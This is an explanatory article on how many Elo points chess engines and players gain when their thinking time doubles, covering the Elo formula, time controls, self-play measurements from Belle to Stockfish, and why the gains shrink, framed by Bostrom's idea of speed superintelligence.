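# Elo gained per doubling of thinking time in chess, and what it says about speed versus skill

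## Elo ratings, chess clocks and what speed and skill mean

The Elo gain per doubling of thinking time measures how much stronger a chess player becomes with twice as long to think. An Elo rating is a number that represents playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Testers can measure the gain for both people and chess engines, the programs that play chess, but far more precisely for engines. They can have a program play thousands of games against a copy of itself that has half the time, then calculate the gain from the score.

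Part of the interest in this figure comes from discussions of superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a speed superintelligence as a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The simplest case is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of an emulation that would write a PhD thesis in an afternoon at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, and do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day at a million times. Bostrom distinguishes this from quality superintelligence, which *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, follows the book in defining as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent.

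An emulation that writes a thesis in an afternoon may just produce the same thesis sooner. The example doesn't show what the emulation could do if it worked until the original deadline. If a mind ran ten or a thousand times faster but improved in no other way, how much better would its work be?

How much speed improves performance presumably depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, proposes a curve for each task, showing how performance rises with speed. In its example, a person running at ten times normal speed who looks up a fact on the internet would find the same fact about ten times sooner. Chess allows a more interesting curve. An organiser can't make a grandmaster's brain run twice as fast but can put twice as much time on the clock, and a player with an hour gets through roughly as much thinking as a double-speed copy would in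 half an hour. The results then show how much the extra thinking improved play, but it is disputable whether they also show how capable a much faster mind would be.

### The Elo scale

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the rating system for the US Chess Federation. It works with expected scores. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and if one player's rating is D points above the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

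expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a 200-point gap, the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76. The other values in the table follow the same way.

| Rating gap D | 10^(−D/400) | Expected score | Points from 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 35 | 0.818 | 0.55 | 55 |
| 70 | 0.668 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 100 | 0.562 | 0.64 | 64 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.76 | 76 |

The regulations of FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, contain a lookup table with the same scores for these gaps. They also describe the scale as "an arbitrary one", and the 400 in the formula is a historical accident. According to lecture notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), the US federation already called 200 points the width of a "class" of players under an older system. Elo kept that width and made it correspond to an expected score of about 75%, and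 doubling it gave the 400. Only rating differences enter the formula, so adding a thousand points to every player's rating would change no prediction.

*Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Because D is in the exponent of the formula, adding rating gaps multiplies the odds. A gap of 70 points means odds of about 3 to 2. If A is 70 points above B, and B is 70 above C, then A should be 140 above C, with odds of about 9 to 4 and an expected score of 69%. Similarly, if one doubling of thinking time brings 70 points and the next brings 60, the two together should bring 130. The model assumes that gaps add in this way, but real players may not fit it exactly.

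Engine testers mostly use the formula in reverse, to compute the rating gap from a match result. If S is the score as a fraction of the points available, the gap is 400 × log10(S/(1−S)). The Stockfish project, which develops one of the strongest engines, gives the example in its FAQ of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner took 19 of the 21 decisive games but scored only 58.5 points out of 100, which is a gap of about 60 Elo. Without the draws, the gap would be about 390.

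Draws can therefore hide a large difference in strength, and nearly every game between top engines ends in a draw if the opening gives both sides equal chances. Testers often use unbalanced openings, which favour one side, so that more games have a winner. This makes the measured Elo gaps larger, so two Elo figures for the same engines can differ because of the openings alone.

Chance also makes small Elo differences hard to measure. In a 100-game match between equal players with no draws, luck typically moves the score by about five points in either direction, equivalent to 35 Elo. Over 10,000 such games, the typical error falls to about 3.5 Elo. This is why Stockfish's developers usually want tens of thousands of games before they trust a small difference.

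### Ratings belong to pools

A match determines only the difference between two players' ratings. To get actual numbers, someone has to choose an anchor, a player or group of players whose rating is set in advance. Everyone in the pool, meaning the group of players who play one another, is then rated relative to that anchor. Ratings from different pools can be impossible to compare, even when the numbers are similar.

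FIDE rates people, while several volunteer groups rate engines. Hardly any games between people and engines connect the two sets of ratings. Stockfish's developers think it is now almost impossible to place their engine on the human scale, because a person would have to play it until they had at least a few draws and wins. An engine rated 3600 is therefore not necessarily 800 points stronger than a world champion rated 2800.

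The engine lists are also separate from one another, so comparing ratings across them can give a false picture of how thinking time affects strength. In January 2026 a forum user noticed that Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 on a list for blitz (very fast) games and 3600 on a list for slower, rapid games, and concluded that at least one list had to be wrong. Compared directly, the two ratings would mean that Stockfish gets 200 points stronger when it has less time to think. Kominek (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, replied that the lists are two unconnected pools, each of which may rank its own members accurately, and that fast games spread the engines' ratings further apart.

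The same problem applies to human ratings. FIDE keeps separate lists for slow, rapid and blitz chess. Everybody is short of time in a blitz tournament, so a player whose moves get much worse may keep the same rating if the opponents' moves get worse by as much. The human lists are loosely connected, because under FIDE's 2021 rapid and blitz regulations, a player who enters a first rapid or blitz event with a slow-chess rating starts from that rating. After that, the ratings change separately. The difference between a player's slow and blitz ratings gives some indication of how the player compares with others at the two speeds, but very little of how much strength the player lost.

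A self-play match avoids the difficulty because the two sides are copies of one program and differ only in a chosen setting, such as thinking time. If the copy with twice the time scores 60%, the doubling gained it 70 Elo under those conditions, regardless of the program's rating on any list.

### Clocks and time controls

Each player in a chess game has a clock that runs only during that player's turn, and a player whose time runs out normally loses. The time control is the rule for how much time each player gets. Most modern controls combine a starting amount with an increment, a small amount of time added for every move. In games between people, "25+10" means 25 minutes at the start and 10 more seconds per move.

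To compare time controls, FIDE assumes that each player makes 60 moves and adds 60 increments to the starting time. A 25+10 game therefore gives each player 25 minutes plus 600 seconds, or 35 minutes. Under the 2021 regulations, a game is rapid if this total is more than 10 but less than 60 minutes, and blitz if it is more than 3 minutes and up to 10. Slow, or classical, chess requires at least 120 minutes per player if either player is rated 2400 or higher, with lower minimums for weaker players.

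Engine testers write time controls in the same form but in seconds, which can cause confusion. For an engine, "10+0.1" means 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move.

| Time control | Players | Total for 60 moves | Average per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 min + 30 s per move, and 30 min more after move 40 | People, classical | 150 min | 150 s |
| 25+10 | People, rapid | 35 min | 35 s |
| 3+2 | People, blitz | 5 min | 5 s |
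| 60+0.6 | Engines | 96 s | 1.6 s |
| 10+0.1 | Engines | 16 s | 0.27 s |

The classical control in the first row is FIDE's standard, according to Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*. It gives players 4.3 times as much time as 25+10, a little over two doublings, and 30 times as much as 3+2, nearly five doublings. The two engine controls differ by a factor of six.

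Doubling the thinking time means doubling both the base time and the increment. Twice 25+10 is 50+20, or 70 minutes, whereas 50+10 gives only 60. A 70-minute game between two grandmasters would not count for any FIDE rating list, because it is too long for rapid and too short for classical.

A more serious gap in the human record is that FIDE does not rate games in which the players have different amounts of time. The official ratings therefore exclude the most direct experiment, in which one person with an hour plays an equally skilled opponent who has half an hour. Evidence about people has to come from other sources, such as the quality of the moves they play at different speeds.

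### What an engine does with its time

An engine chooses its move by searching through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. One move by one side is a ply, and each position the engine examines is a node. The engine scores the position at the end of each line. Older programs calculated this score from rules about factors such as material and king safety, while Stockfish now uses a small neural network. The engine then works backwards through the tree to find the best first move, assuming that each side picks its best option at every turn. Stockfish searches to a depth of one ply, then two, then three, and continues for as long as its time allows.

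More time therefore lets an engine search more nodes and reach a greater depth. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, time is roughly proportional to the number of nodes, which grows exponentially with depth. If the engine looked at all of, say, 30 legal moves in every position, each extra ply would require 30 times as many nodes, and doubling the time would add only a fifth of a ply. According to Stockfish's FAQ, such a search would get no further than a depth of 8 or perhaps 10, even at millions of positions per second. Real engines search deeper by pruning, or skipping lines that look poor. At a depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1 considers on average about 1.5 moves per ply. If that ratio held for the next ply as well, doubling the time would add about 1.7 plies. However, pruning sometimes makes the engine discard a short forced win and find it only much later.

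Depth has a large effect on strength. Strittmatter and colleagues limited Stockfish 8 to a depth of 12 to make it about as strong as the professionals they were studying, and put its rating at around 2700. They put the same program at about 3150 at a depth of 21, and at about 3300 with no limit. The first figure rests on a comparison with human moves, the second on a published approximation and the third on an engine list, so the differences between these rough figures don't measure how much strength depth adds. The figures do show that one program, with its evaluation unchanged, can go from grandmaster level to well beyond any human player by searching further.

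### Speed and skill

Skill is how strongly a player plays with a fixed amount of thinking. Speed is how much thinking the player gets done in a fixed amount of clock time. For an engine, a faster processor adds speed and a better evaluation function adds skill. Both help win games, and a rating does not distinguish between them.

Two invented players, Marta and Jonas, play at 2200 and 2100 when each has half an hour, so Marta should score 64%. In this example, each doubling of thinking time adds 70 points for either player, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic; real gains shrink as the time grows. If Jonas's brain ran four times faster and nothing else about it changed, he would fit two hours of thinking into his half hour. Those two doublings would raise him to 2240, and he should score about 56% against Marta. Anyone looking at the results would call him the better player. But if Marta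 had two hours and Jonas still had half an hour, both would do the same amount of thinking, and Marta should again score 64%, because Jonas has become faster but no more skilled.

Speed and skill are hard to separate in human players. Someone who does well at blitz may think quickly, or may see good moves with little thought, and the score is the same either way. Engines are easier to study because a tester can count the nodes they search and change the thinking time without changing the program.

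## How many Elo points an engine gains when its thinking time doubles

An engine's gain per doubling depends on how much time it had to begin with. If R(t) is its rating when it has time t for each move, the gain at that point is

G(t) = R(2t) − R(t)

where both ratings belong to the same pool. A self-play match between a copy with time 2t and a copy with time t measures the gain directly.

Many tests multiply the time by a factor other than two. A factor of k equals log2(k) doublings, which is 3 for a factor of 8, 3.32 for a factor of 10 and 0.38 for 30% extra time. Dividing the Elo difference by the number of doublings gives the average gain per doubling over the range. If G(t) were the same at every t, a graph of rating against the logarithm of time would be a straight line, and each further 100 points would require multiplying the time by the same factor.

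For an engine that thinks only during its own turn, doubling the processor's speed has the same effect as doubling the thinking time, so the two kinds of measurement can be compared. Some engines also think during the opponent's turn, which players call pondering. Extra time for one side then also helps the other, so testers usually switch pondering off. Testers usually report a 95% margin of error, which is about twice the typical error from luck.

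### Belle and the rule of 100 points

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson measured the value of deeper search using Belle, a chess machine he and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs. He fixed the depth of search, not the time. Copies of Belle that searched 3 to 8 plies ahead each played 20 games against a copy that searched one ply deeper. The 3-ply copy scored 4 points out of 20 against the 4-ply copy, a gap of about 240 Elo. The 4-ply copy scored 5½ against the 5-ply copy, a gap of about 170. Thompson then ran a larger experiment in which copies that searched 4 to 9 plies ahead each played 20 games against every other copy.

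Luck can strongly affect the result of a 20-game match. If none of the games were draws, a 16–4 result would be consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about 60 to 420 Elo points. Any one of these matches is therefore nearly useless as a measurement, though the whole series gives a rough estimate.

The computer scientist Monty Newborn suggested that doubling the speed of a program of this kind adds 100 rating points. Comparing this rule with Thompson's results requires knowing how many doublings an extra ply takes. Belle considered every legal move, but a standard shortcut called alpha-beta pruning let it skip replies that could not affect its choice. Each further ply therefore took about 5.5 times as many nodes, instead of 30 or so. Since log2(5.5) is about 2.46, an extra ply took 2.46 doublings, or 246 points by Newborn's rule, which people rounded to 250. Thompson's gaps of 240 and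 170 points per ply come to about 98 and 68 points per doubling.

An account of the larger experiment from 1983 reported that the relation held between 4 and 6 plies but that ratings rose more slowly than the rule predicted at greater depths, so the first data already showed signs of a shrinking gain. Thompson similarly recalled in a 2005 oral history that each doubling had brought a hundred points in that era, but that the curve was going to level off somewhere and Belle was still on the steep part. The 100-point figure stayed in use long after the conditions that produced it had changed. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, the forum user JayRod found that Newborn still gave the figure as 100 points in his 2011 book *Beyond Deep Blue*.

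The IBM team that built Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a lower figure. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that, when planning its hardware, the team expected 200 Elo for every tenfold increase in speed. (This is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Belle's designer.) A tenfold increase is about 3.32 doublings, so the team expected about 60 points per doubling. To gain another 400 points, a team would have to make its machine 16 times faster under Newborn's rule and 100 times faster under the Deep Blue team's.

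Using chess programs from 1957 to 2019, Neil Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling. Because the later programs had better programming as well as faster computers, a trend line through their ratings can't cleanly separate the two effects. The figure describes the overall progress of computer chess, and G(t) for a single engine could be higher or lower.

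### Matches with thousands of games

By the 2010s, hobbyists could play thousands of engine games on a home computer, and most of the good measurements come from them. Kai Laskos, a regular on the TalkChess forum, tested Komodo 5, one of the leading engines of 2012, against Houdini 3 rather than against itself. Houdini always had one second per move, while Komodo had half a second, one, two or four seconds. *Elo points gain from doubling time* reports that Komodo gained 107, 93 and 81 Elo points from the three successive doublings. With 2,000 to 4,000 games at each speed, the margin of error on each gain is roughly 15 points.

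Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and one of Komodo's developers, replied in the same thread with a check that required no new games. Each version of Komodo came in a 32-bit and a 64-bit form, which played identically except that the 64-bit form ran almost exactly twice as fast, and the public rating lists had tested both. Kaufman found an average difference of 90 Elo points at blitz speed. At 40 moves in 40 minutes, which is ten times slower, the average over seven versions was 71, and all seven differences fell between 62 and 82.

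According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics*, Laskos published a longer series for Houdini 3 in July 2013, this time using self-play and a fixed number of nodes per move, which makes the result independent of the computer. Houdini gained 303 points when it went from 2,000 nodes per move to 4,000, and the next ten doublings added 280, 237, 208, 179, 156, 136, 134, 115, 93 and 79. The last doubling was from 2 million nodes to 4 million, which one processor core could search in a few seconds. In total, Houdini gained 1,920 points from thinking 2,048 times as long, but more than half of that came from the first four doublings, when it was still searching very few positions.

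*Doubling of time control* (Andreas Strangmüller, 2016) reports what is probably the most careful series of this kind. Strangmüller had Komodo 9.3 play against itself on one processor core, without pondering or endgame databases. He doubled the time eight times, and each step consisted of 3,000 games from 1,500 openings.

| Komodo 9.3's time control | Average seconds per move over 60 moves | Gain in Elo |
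|---|---|---|
| 10+0.1 to 20+0.2 | 0.27 to 0.53 | 144 |
| 20+0.2 to 40+0.4 | 0.53 to 1.1 | 133 |
| 40+0.4 to 80+0.8 | 1.1 to 2.1 | 112 |
| 80+0.8 to 160+1.6 | 2.1 to 4.3 | 101 |
| 160+1.6 to 320+3.2 | 4.3 to 8.5 | 93 |
| 320+3.2 to 640+6.4 | 8.5 to 17 | 73 |
| 640+6.4 to 1280+12.8 | 17 to 34 | 59 |
| 1280+12.8 to 2560+25.6 | 34 to 68 | 51 |

The win, draw and loss counts imply a margin of error of about 9 points for the first gain and 6 for the last, so the fall from 144 to 51 points is far too large to be luck. The eight gains add up to 766 points for 256 times the thinking time. The slowest copy had over an hour for its 60 moves, about as long as a person gets in a slow rapid game.

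Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine Rebel, ran a similar series with Stockfish 9, the current version in 2018, and published the results on the *Experiments* page of rebel13.nl. Doubling the time for 40 moves gained 109 Elo points when starting from 15 seconds, 94 from 30 seconds, 83 from one minute and 66 from two minutes, in matches of 500 or 1,000 games each. The gains from 5, 10 and 20 minutes were 46, 52 and 45 points, but those matches had only 100 or 200 games each and margins of error of 30 to 40 points, so the apparent levelling-off may not be real.

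In a 2021 series of Stockfish 8 matches, doubling the time from 45 seconds to 90, the longest tested, gained only 14 points. The match between those two times had 100 games, so its margin of error was about 40 points even if most games were draws. Schröder's figure of 94 points for Stockfish 9 came from a similar amount of time per move and ten times as many games. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large, so the hardware or settings probably differed too, but the 14 is still a poor guide to the value of a doubling. At shorter times, where some matches had 1,000 games, the gains rose steeply as the time shrank, as they had for Houdini.

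For Houdini 3, Komodo 9.3 and Stockfish 9, each doubling of thinking time gains on average 13 or 14% less than the one before. At that rate the gain halves after about five doublings, or 32 times the thinking time. The gain fell more slowly for Gaviota, a weaker engine that Adam Hair tested by node count. It gained 194 points going from 2,000 nodes to 4,000 and 124 going from 128,000 to 256,000, a decline of about 7% per doubling.

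These curves also don't show where the gains end. If Komodo 9.3's gains kept shrinking by 14% per doubling forever, it would gain a little over 300 more points after Strangmüller's last step. In a later part of *Doubling of time control*, another forum member fitted a different curve to the same eight numbers, and that curve levels off after less than 100 more points.

### What a ply is worth now

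Thompson's original fixed-depth design also has modern versions. Hair played Houdini 2.0c against itself at depths from 2 to 17, mostly with 2,000 games per pairing, and posted the results in *Elo points gain from doubling time*. The gain fell unevenly, from 256 points for the third ply to 87 for the seventeenth. The ninth ply added 235 points, more than any of the five before it, because Houdini's search changes at that depth. Houdini's author advised ignoring the steps on either side of it.

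These figures can't be used as the gain per doubling, because searching one ply deeper now takes much less extra computation. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, lists how many nodes each version needs to reach a given depth from the starting position. Stockfish 9 took about 28,000 nodes to reach depth 10 and 208 million to reach depth 30. That is a factor of 1.56 per ply, or 0.64 of a doubling, compared with 2.46 doublings per ply for Belle. In Schröder's matches on rebel13.nl, an extra ply was worth an average of 37 points to Stockfish 9 at depths of 18 to 25. Dividing by 0.64 gives about 58 points per doubling, similar to the gains he measured in timed games.

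### Stronger engines gain less at the same speed

Each of these series follows one engine as its thinking time grows. In October 2021 Schröder compared eleven engines at the same thinking times and published the results on rebel13.nl. Each engine played itself from balanced openings, with one second per move against two, two against four, four against eight, and eight against sixteen.

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 s | 2 to 4 s | 4 to 8 s | 8 to 16 s | Sum of the four gains |
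|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 112 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 | 154 |
| Dragon 2.0 | 3600 | 68 | 52 | 45 | 29 | 194 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 297 |
| Koivisto 6.0 | 3400 | 80 | 57 | 53 | 47 | 237 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 361 |
| Counter 3.8 | 3000 | 89 | 103 | 66 | 82 | 340 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 120 | 106 | 89 | 71 | 386 |
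| ProDeo 3.1 | 2800 | 127 | 92 | 112 | 88 | 419 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 471 |
| Zevra 2.4 | 2600 | 101 | 95 | 61 | 85 | 342 |

The gain usually falls across each row, as the thinking time grows, and usually rises down each column, as the engines get weaker. With one second per move, a doubling added 38 points to Stockfish 14's rating and 121 to that of Fruit 2.1, which is about a thousand points weaker.

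The gain per doubling also shrinks proportionally more for the strong engines. The top three's average gain fell by half, from 53 points for the first doubling to 26 for the last, while the bottom five's fell by about a fifth, from 112 to 88. Fruit's gain hardly fell.

The individual numbers are less reliable than the pattern. The sixteen-second copies of Stockfish 14 and Dragon 2.5 each played 1,000 games, about 250 against each of four opponents. For a match of that length, the margin of error is around 14 points for Stockfish 14, and it would be around 30 for the weakest engines if their matches were as short. So Stockfish 14's rise from 15 to 24 and Zevra's from 61 to 85 could easily be luck.

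Schröder also ran matches with larger time differences, which test whether the gains add up as the Elo model assumes. Dragon 2.5's gains over four separate doublings sum to 154 points, but it scored 74.4% in a direct match with sixteen seconds against one, which is equivalent to 185 points. For Stockfish 14, the sum is 112 and the direct result 121. In the older Stockfish 9 series, the direct result was lower than the sum: three doublings added up to 286 points, but a match with eight times the time gave 253. Totals over many doublings are therefore less precise than the error margins for the separate steps suggest.

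Stockfish 11 doesn't fit the pattern, because it was about 100 points stronger than Koivisto and still gained more from every doubling. Schröder pointed out that it was the group's strongest engine with a hand-written evaluation, while its closest rivals used neural networks.

A tournament in *Useful data* supports the idea that the type of evaluation matters. Stockfish versions 7 to 15 played at 5+0.05, each with the normal time and again with 20% more. From unbalanced openings, the extra time was worth 38 Elo points to version 7 and about 40 to version 11, although version 11 was 231 points stronger. The gain fell only after Stockfish adopted a neural network in version 12, to 28 points for version 13 and about 25 for version 15. The margins of error are 4 to 7 points. Since 20% more time is 0.26 of a doubling, this is roughly 145 points per doubling for version 7 and 93 for version 15.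 So stronger engines do not always gain less from extra time, and even a very strong engine gains a lot when playing very fast.

### The rule of 70 points

Chess programmers have often said that a doubling is worth about 70 Elo. Measurements support this for the leading engines of roughly 2010 to 2018 at two to thirty seconds per move. Within that range, Kaufman's figure for Komodo is 71 points, and Komodo 9.3 gained 73 going from 8.5 to 17 seconds. In *Useful data*, an older Stockfish with eight times as much time (480+4.8 against 60+0.6) beat itself by 218 ± 16 points, or about 73 per doubling.

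Outside that range the rule can be wrong by a factor of two or more. Results on the same page imply that an older Stockfish gained 393 points from eight times the time at 10+0.1, or 131 per doubling. At sixteen seconds per move, Fruit still gained 112 points per doubling, while Stockfish 14 gained 24. One formula Laskos had offered for Komodo, 100 × (seconds per move)^−0.15, gives 46 points at 40 moves in two hours. By 2020 he had given up on such general statements because the gain depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula handles draws. He wrote in *Doubling of time control* that "only in very well defined conditions such questions make sense."

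The top engines have since moved further from the rule. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, wrote that a doubling used to bring about 70 points and now brings the top engines "almost 0". He gave no measurements, but some of the Stockfish project's results come close to testing the claim. After Stockfish 17 came out in 2024, the project matched it against Stockfish 14, first with equal time and then with four, six and eight times as much for the older engine. Stockfish 17's time stayed fixed within each series, so the change in the result shows how much Stockfish 14 gained from the extra time. Each match had over 70,000 games, which kept the error margins below about two points.

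| Stockfish 14's time control | Gain per doubling, ordinary openings | Gain per doubling, unbalanced openings |
|---|---|---|
| 10+0.1 to 40+0.4 | 49 | 62 |
| 40+0.4 to 80+0.8 | 26 | 59 |
| 60+0.6 to 240+2.4 | 26 | 38 |
| 240+2.4 to 480+4.8 | 12 | 42 |

The last row covers thinking times of about 6 to 13 seconds per move. Komodo 9.3 gained 70 to 90 points from a doubling in that range. Stockfish 14 gained 12 from ordinary openings, and would presumably gain less if it had hours to think. In long games from the normal starting position, top engines draw nearly 100% of the time, according to the Stockfish project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so "almost 0" is about right under those conditions.

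It is wrong for unbalanced openings, where Stockfish 14 still gained 42 points in the last row. Newer engines also gain a good deal from extra time. In one test in *Useful data*, developers disabled a shortcut in a development version of Stockfish 17, which left its evaluations unchanged but cut its speed from 1.29 million to 0.70 million nodes per second. At 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move, it lost 68 points, give or take 9.5, which corresponds to 76 points per doubling. Pohl (2025), who runs an engine rating list, gave Torch 3 30% more than its usual three minutes plus a second per move. Torch, which was 47 points below Stockfish 17 on his list, gained 20 points over 15,000 games against other engines. At the same rate, a full doubling would gain it about 53, give or take 15.

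For Stockfish 14, playing from ordinary openings, doubling the thinking time added 49 Elo points at a fraction of a second per move and 12 at several seconds. One reply to Blass was that if doubling the time added nothing, one could keep halving it without ever weakening the engine, but that would follow only if the gain were near zero at every speed.

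## Why each further doubling adds less

Komodo 9.3 gained 144 Elo points from its first doubling of thinking time and 51 from its eighth. Later doublings may have improved its play less, or the way testers measure strength may have hidden a growing share of the improvement.

Even if every doubling added the same Elo, later seconds would add less Elo than earlier ones, because an early doubling might add one second and a later one 32. In the discussion that Blass started, the forum member Christopher Whittington argued that the longer an engine has been thinking, the longer it takes to search one ply deeper, so its chances to change its move become rarer. That would explain why each extra second adds less, but not why each doubling does, since Stockfish 9 gained roughly one and a half plies per doubling however long it had already been thinking. The gain per doubling can fall only if the engine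 changes its move less often at each ply, or if those changes improve its results less.

### How often another ply changes the move

In 1985 Newborn, who also proposed the rule of 100 points per doubling, suggested that the value of an extra ply depends on how often it changes the program's choice of move. Guid and Bratko (2007), in *Factors Affecting Diminishing Returns for Searching Deeper*, give the hypothesis as

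RI(d+1) = RI(d) × BC(d+1) / BC(d)

Here RI(d+1) is the rating gained by searching d+1 plies instead of d, and BC(d) is the share of positions in which a d-ply search prefers a different move from a (d−1)-ply search. If the eighth ply changes the move in 30% of positions and gains 150 points, a ninth ply that changes it in 24% should gain 120.

The hypothesis would let researchers estimate the value of deeper search without playing games. Newborn had Belle search 447 positions from real games to a depth of 11 plies. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that the results correlated closely with those of Thompson's matches between copies of Belle.

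Hyatt and Newborn (1997) repeated the experiment with Hyatt's program Crafty, which searched 347 positions to 14 plies. From 9 plies onwards, each new ply still changed the move in 15 to 17% of positions, and this rate hardly fell with depth. Hyatt and Newborn therefore expected deeper searches to keep bringing significant improvement. Heinz (1999) found a similar rate with the program DarkThought, which changed its move in an average of 16% of searches at 11 to 14 plies.

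If Newborn's formula is right, a steady rate of change means a steady gain per ply, so these results were evidence against diminishing returns. But a rate of 16% measured on about 350 positions has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a slow decline could easily go unnoticed. Guid and Bratko had Crafty and Rybka, then the top-rated program, each search more than 40,000 positions from World Championship games to 12 plies, and found a clear decline. The table gives the percentage of positions in which each ply changed the move.

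| Program and type of position | 3rd ply | 6th ply | 9th ply | 12th ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, level or slightly better | 36.0 | 32.3 | 27.8 | 23.2 |
| Crafty, ahead by two pawns or more | 37.4 | 26.6 | 22.4 | 17.9 |
| Rybka, level or slightly better | 28.6 | 25.4 | 22.5 | 19.0 |
| Rybka, ahead by two pawns or more | 22.4 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The margins of error are under one percentage point for the level positions and at most two for the others. Rybka, which was over 250 Elo points stronger than Crafty, changed its move less often at every depth. Guid and Bratko attribute this to its better evaluation, which would also help explain why stronger engines tend to gain less from extra time. Both programs changed their moves less often when they were well ahead, perhaps because several moves win in such positions. A journal version of the study (Guid and Bratko, 2007) added a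 third program, Shredder, and reached the same conclusions.

Heinz objected, though, that a program could keep switching between a few good moves without playing any better. He therefore also counted "fresh" moves, which *Experimental Results* defines as moves that the program had not preferred at any earlier depth. These made up 30 to 50% of DarkThought's changes. In Crafty's level positions, the fresh share of changes fell from 54% at the sixth ply to 32% at the twelfth. By then, a third of the changes went back to the move that Crafty had preferred two plies earlier.

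Some of that fall is inevitable, because the deeper a program has searched, the more moves it has already ranked first at some point, and the fewer are left to be new. Even a new first choice may be no better than the old one, so the only way to find out how much the changes matter is to play the games.

### Draws limit the measurable gain

Frequent draws between strong copies of an engine limit the Elo gap between them. Suppose that 90 games out of 100 are draws and the copy with more time wins the other 10. That copy scores only 10 + 45 = 55 points, which corresponds to a gap of 35 Elo. More generally, if a fraction d of the games are draws, the better side can average at most 1 − d/2 points per game, so the gap can be at most 400 × log10((2 − d)/d).

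| Share of draws | Highest possible score | Largest possible Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% | 301 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 70% | 65% | 108 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |

If longer thinking makes both copies harder to beat, draws become more common and the largest possible gain shrinks. The measured gain could then fall even if the copy with more time still finds better moves.

Researchers took a long time to establish that the gain per ply falls. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) noted that in several chess experiments, a program searching one ply deeper than its copy scored about 80% regardless of depth, whereas in Othello and checkers each extra ply brought less than the one before. They argued that returns diminish in chess too, but that programs searching up to nine plies made so many errors that the effect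 didn't show. Heinz thought the earlier matches had too few games to settle the question. Most had between 16 and 80, and he estimated that at least 1,000 were necessary.

Heinz then had Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, play matches against copies of itself that searched one ply less. He was the first to show diminishing returns in such matches with 95% confidence. Haworth reanalysed the results in *Self-Play* in 2003, by which time each match had 3,000 games, and found the evidence even stronger than Heinz had thought. The last column below applies the usual Elo formula to wins and losses only.

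| Depths in plies | Wins | Draws | Losses | Gain in Elo | Gain without draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 250 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 301 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 257 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 | 254 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 | 250 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 | 202 |
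| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 | 193 |

The Elo gain fell by almost half between the sixth ply and the twelfth when draws were counted in the usual way, but by less than a quarter when they were left out. Without draws, it didn't fall at all before the eleventh ply. The deeper copy won 4.2 games for every loss at both 6 and 10 plies, so the growing share of draws can explain the whole fall from 159 to 115 Elo between those depths. By 12 plies it won only 3.0 games for every loss. That drop is unlikely to be luck, because the margin of error on the figures without draws is roughly 20 Elo points.

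Newborn's formula can be compared with these results only across different programs. Between the sixth ply and the twelfth, the rate at which Crafty and Rybka changed their moves in level positions fell to 72% and 75% of its starting value, respectively. Fritz's gain fell to 53% of its starting value with draws included and to 77% without them. So a falling rate of change and a rising share of draws could together account for the whole decline. But the agreement may be partly accidental, because the rates for Crafty and Rybka fell steadily, while Fritz's gain without draws held up until the eleventh ply.

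It is debatable whether the effect of draws is a fault in the measurement. In *Doubling of time control*, the forum member Dann Corbit called the falling gains evidence of a fundamental flaw in the Elo model, because an engine with an hour to think clearly chooses better moves than one with a second. The moves may be better, but Elo measures only results. If a copy of the engine with half the time already plays well enough to draw, its opponent's better moves usually don't change the result.

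In *Doubling of time control*, Laskos compared chess with checkers. The checkers program Chinook eventually drew 99% of its games against itself, and about ten years later researchers proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play. Laskos suspected that chess was going the same way, and that the rising share of draws reflected real progress towards perfect play. On that view, the gains shrink because there are fewer games left that an engine could win by playing better. No one has proved that chess is a draw, but the results of the top engines make it likely.

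### Openings, opponents and self-play

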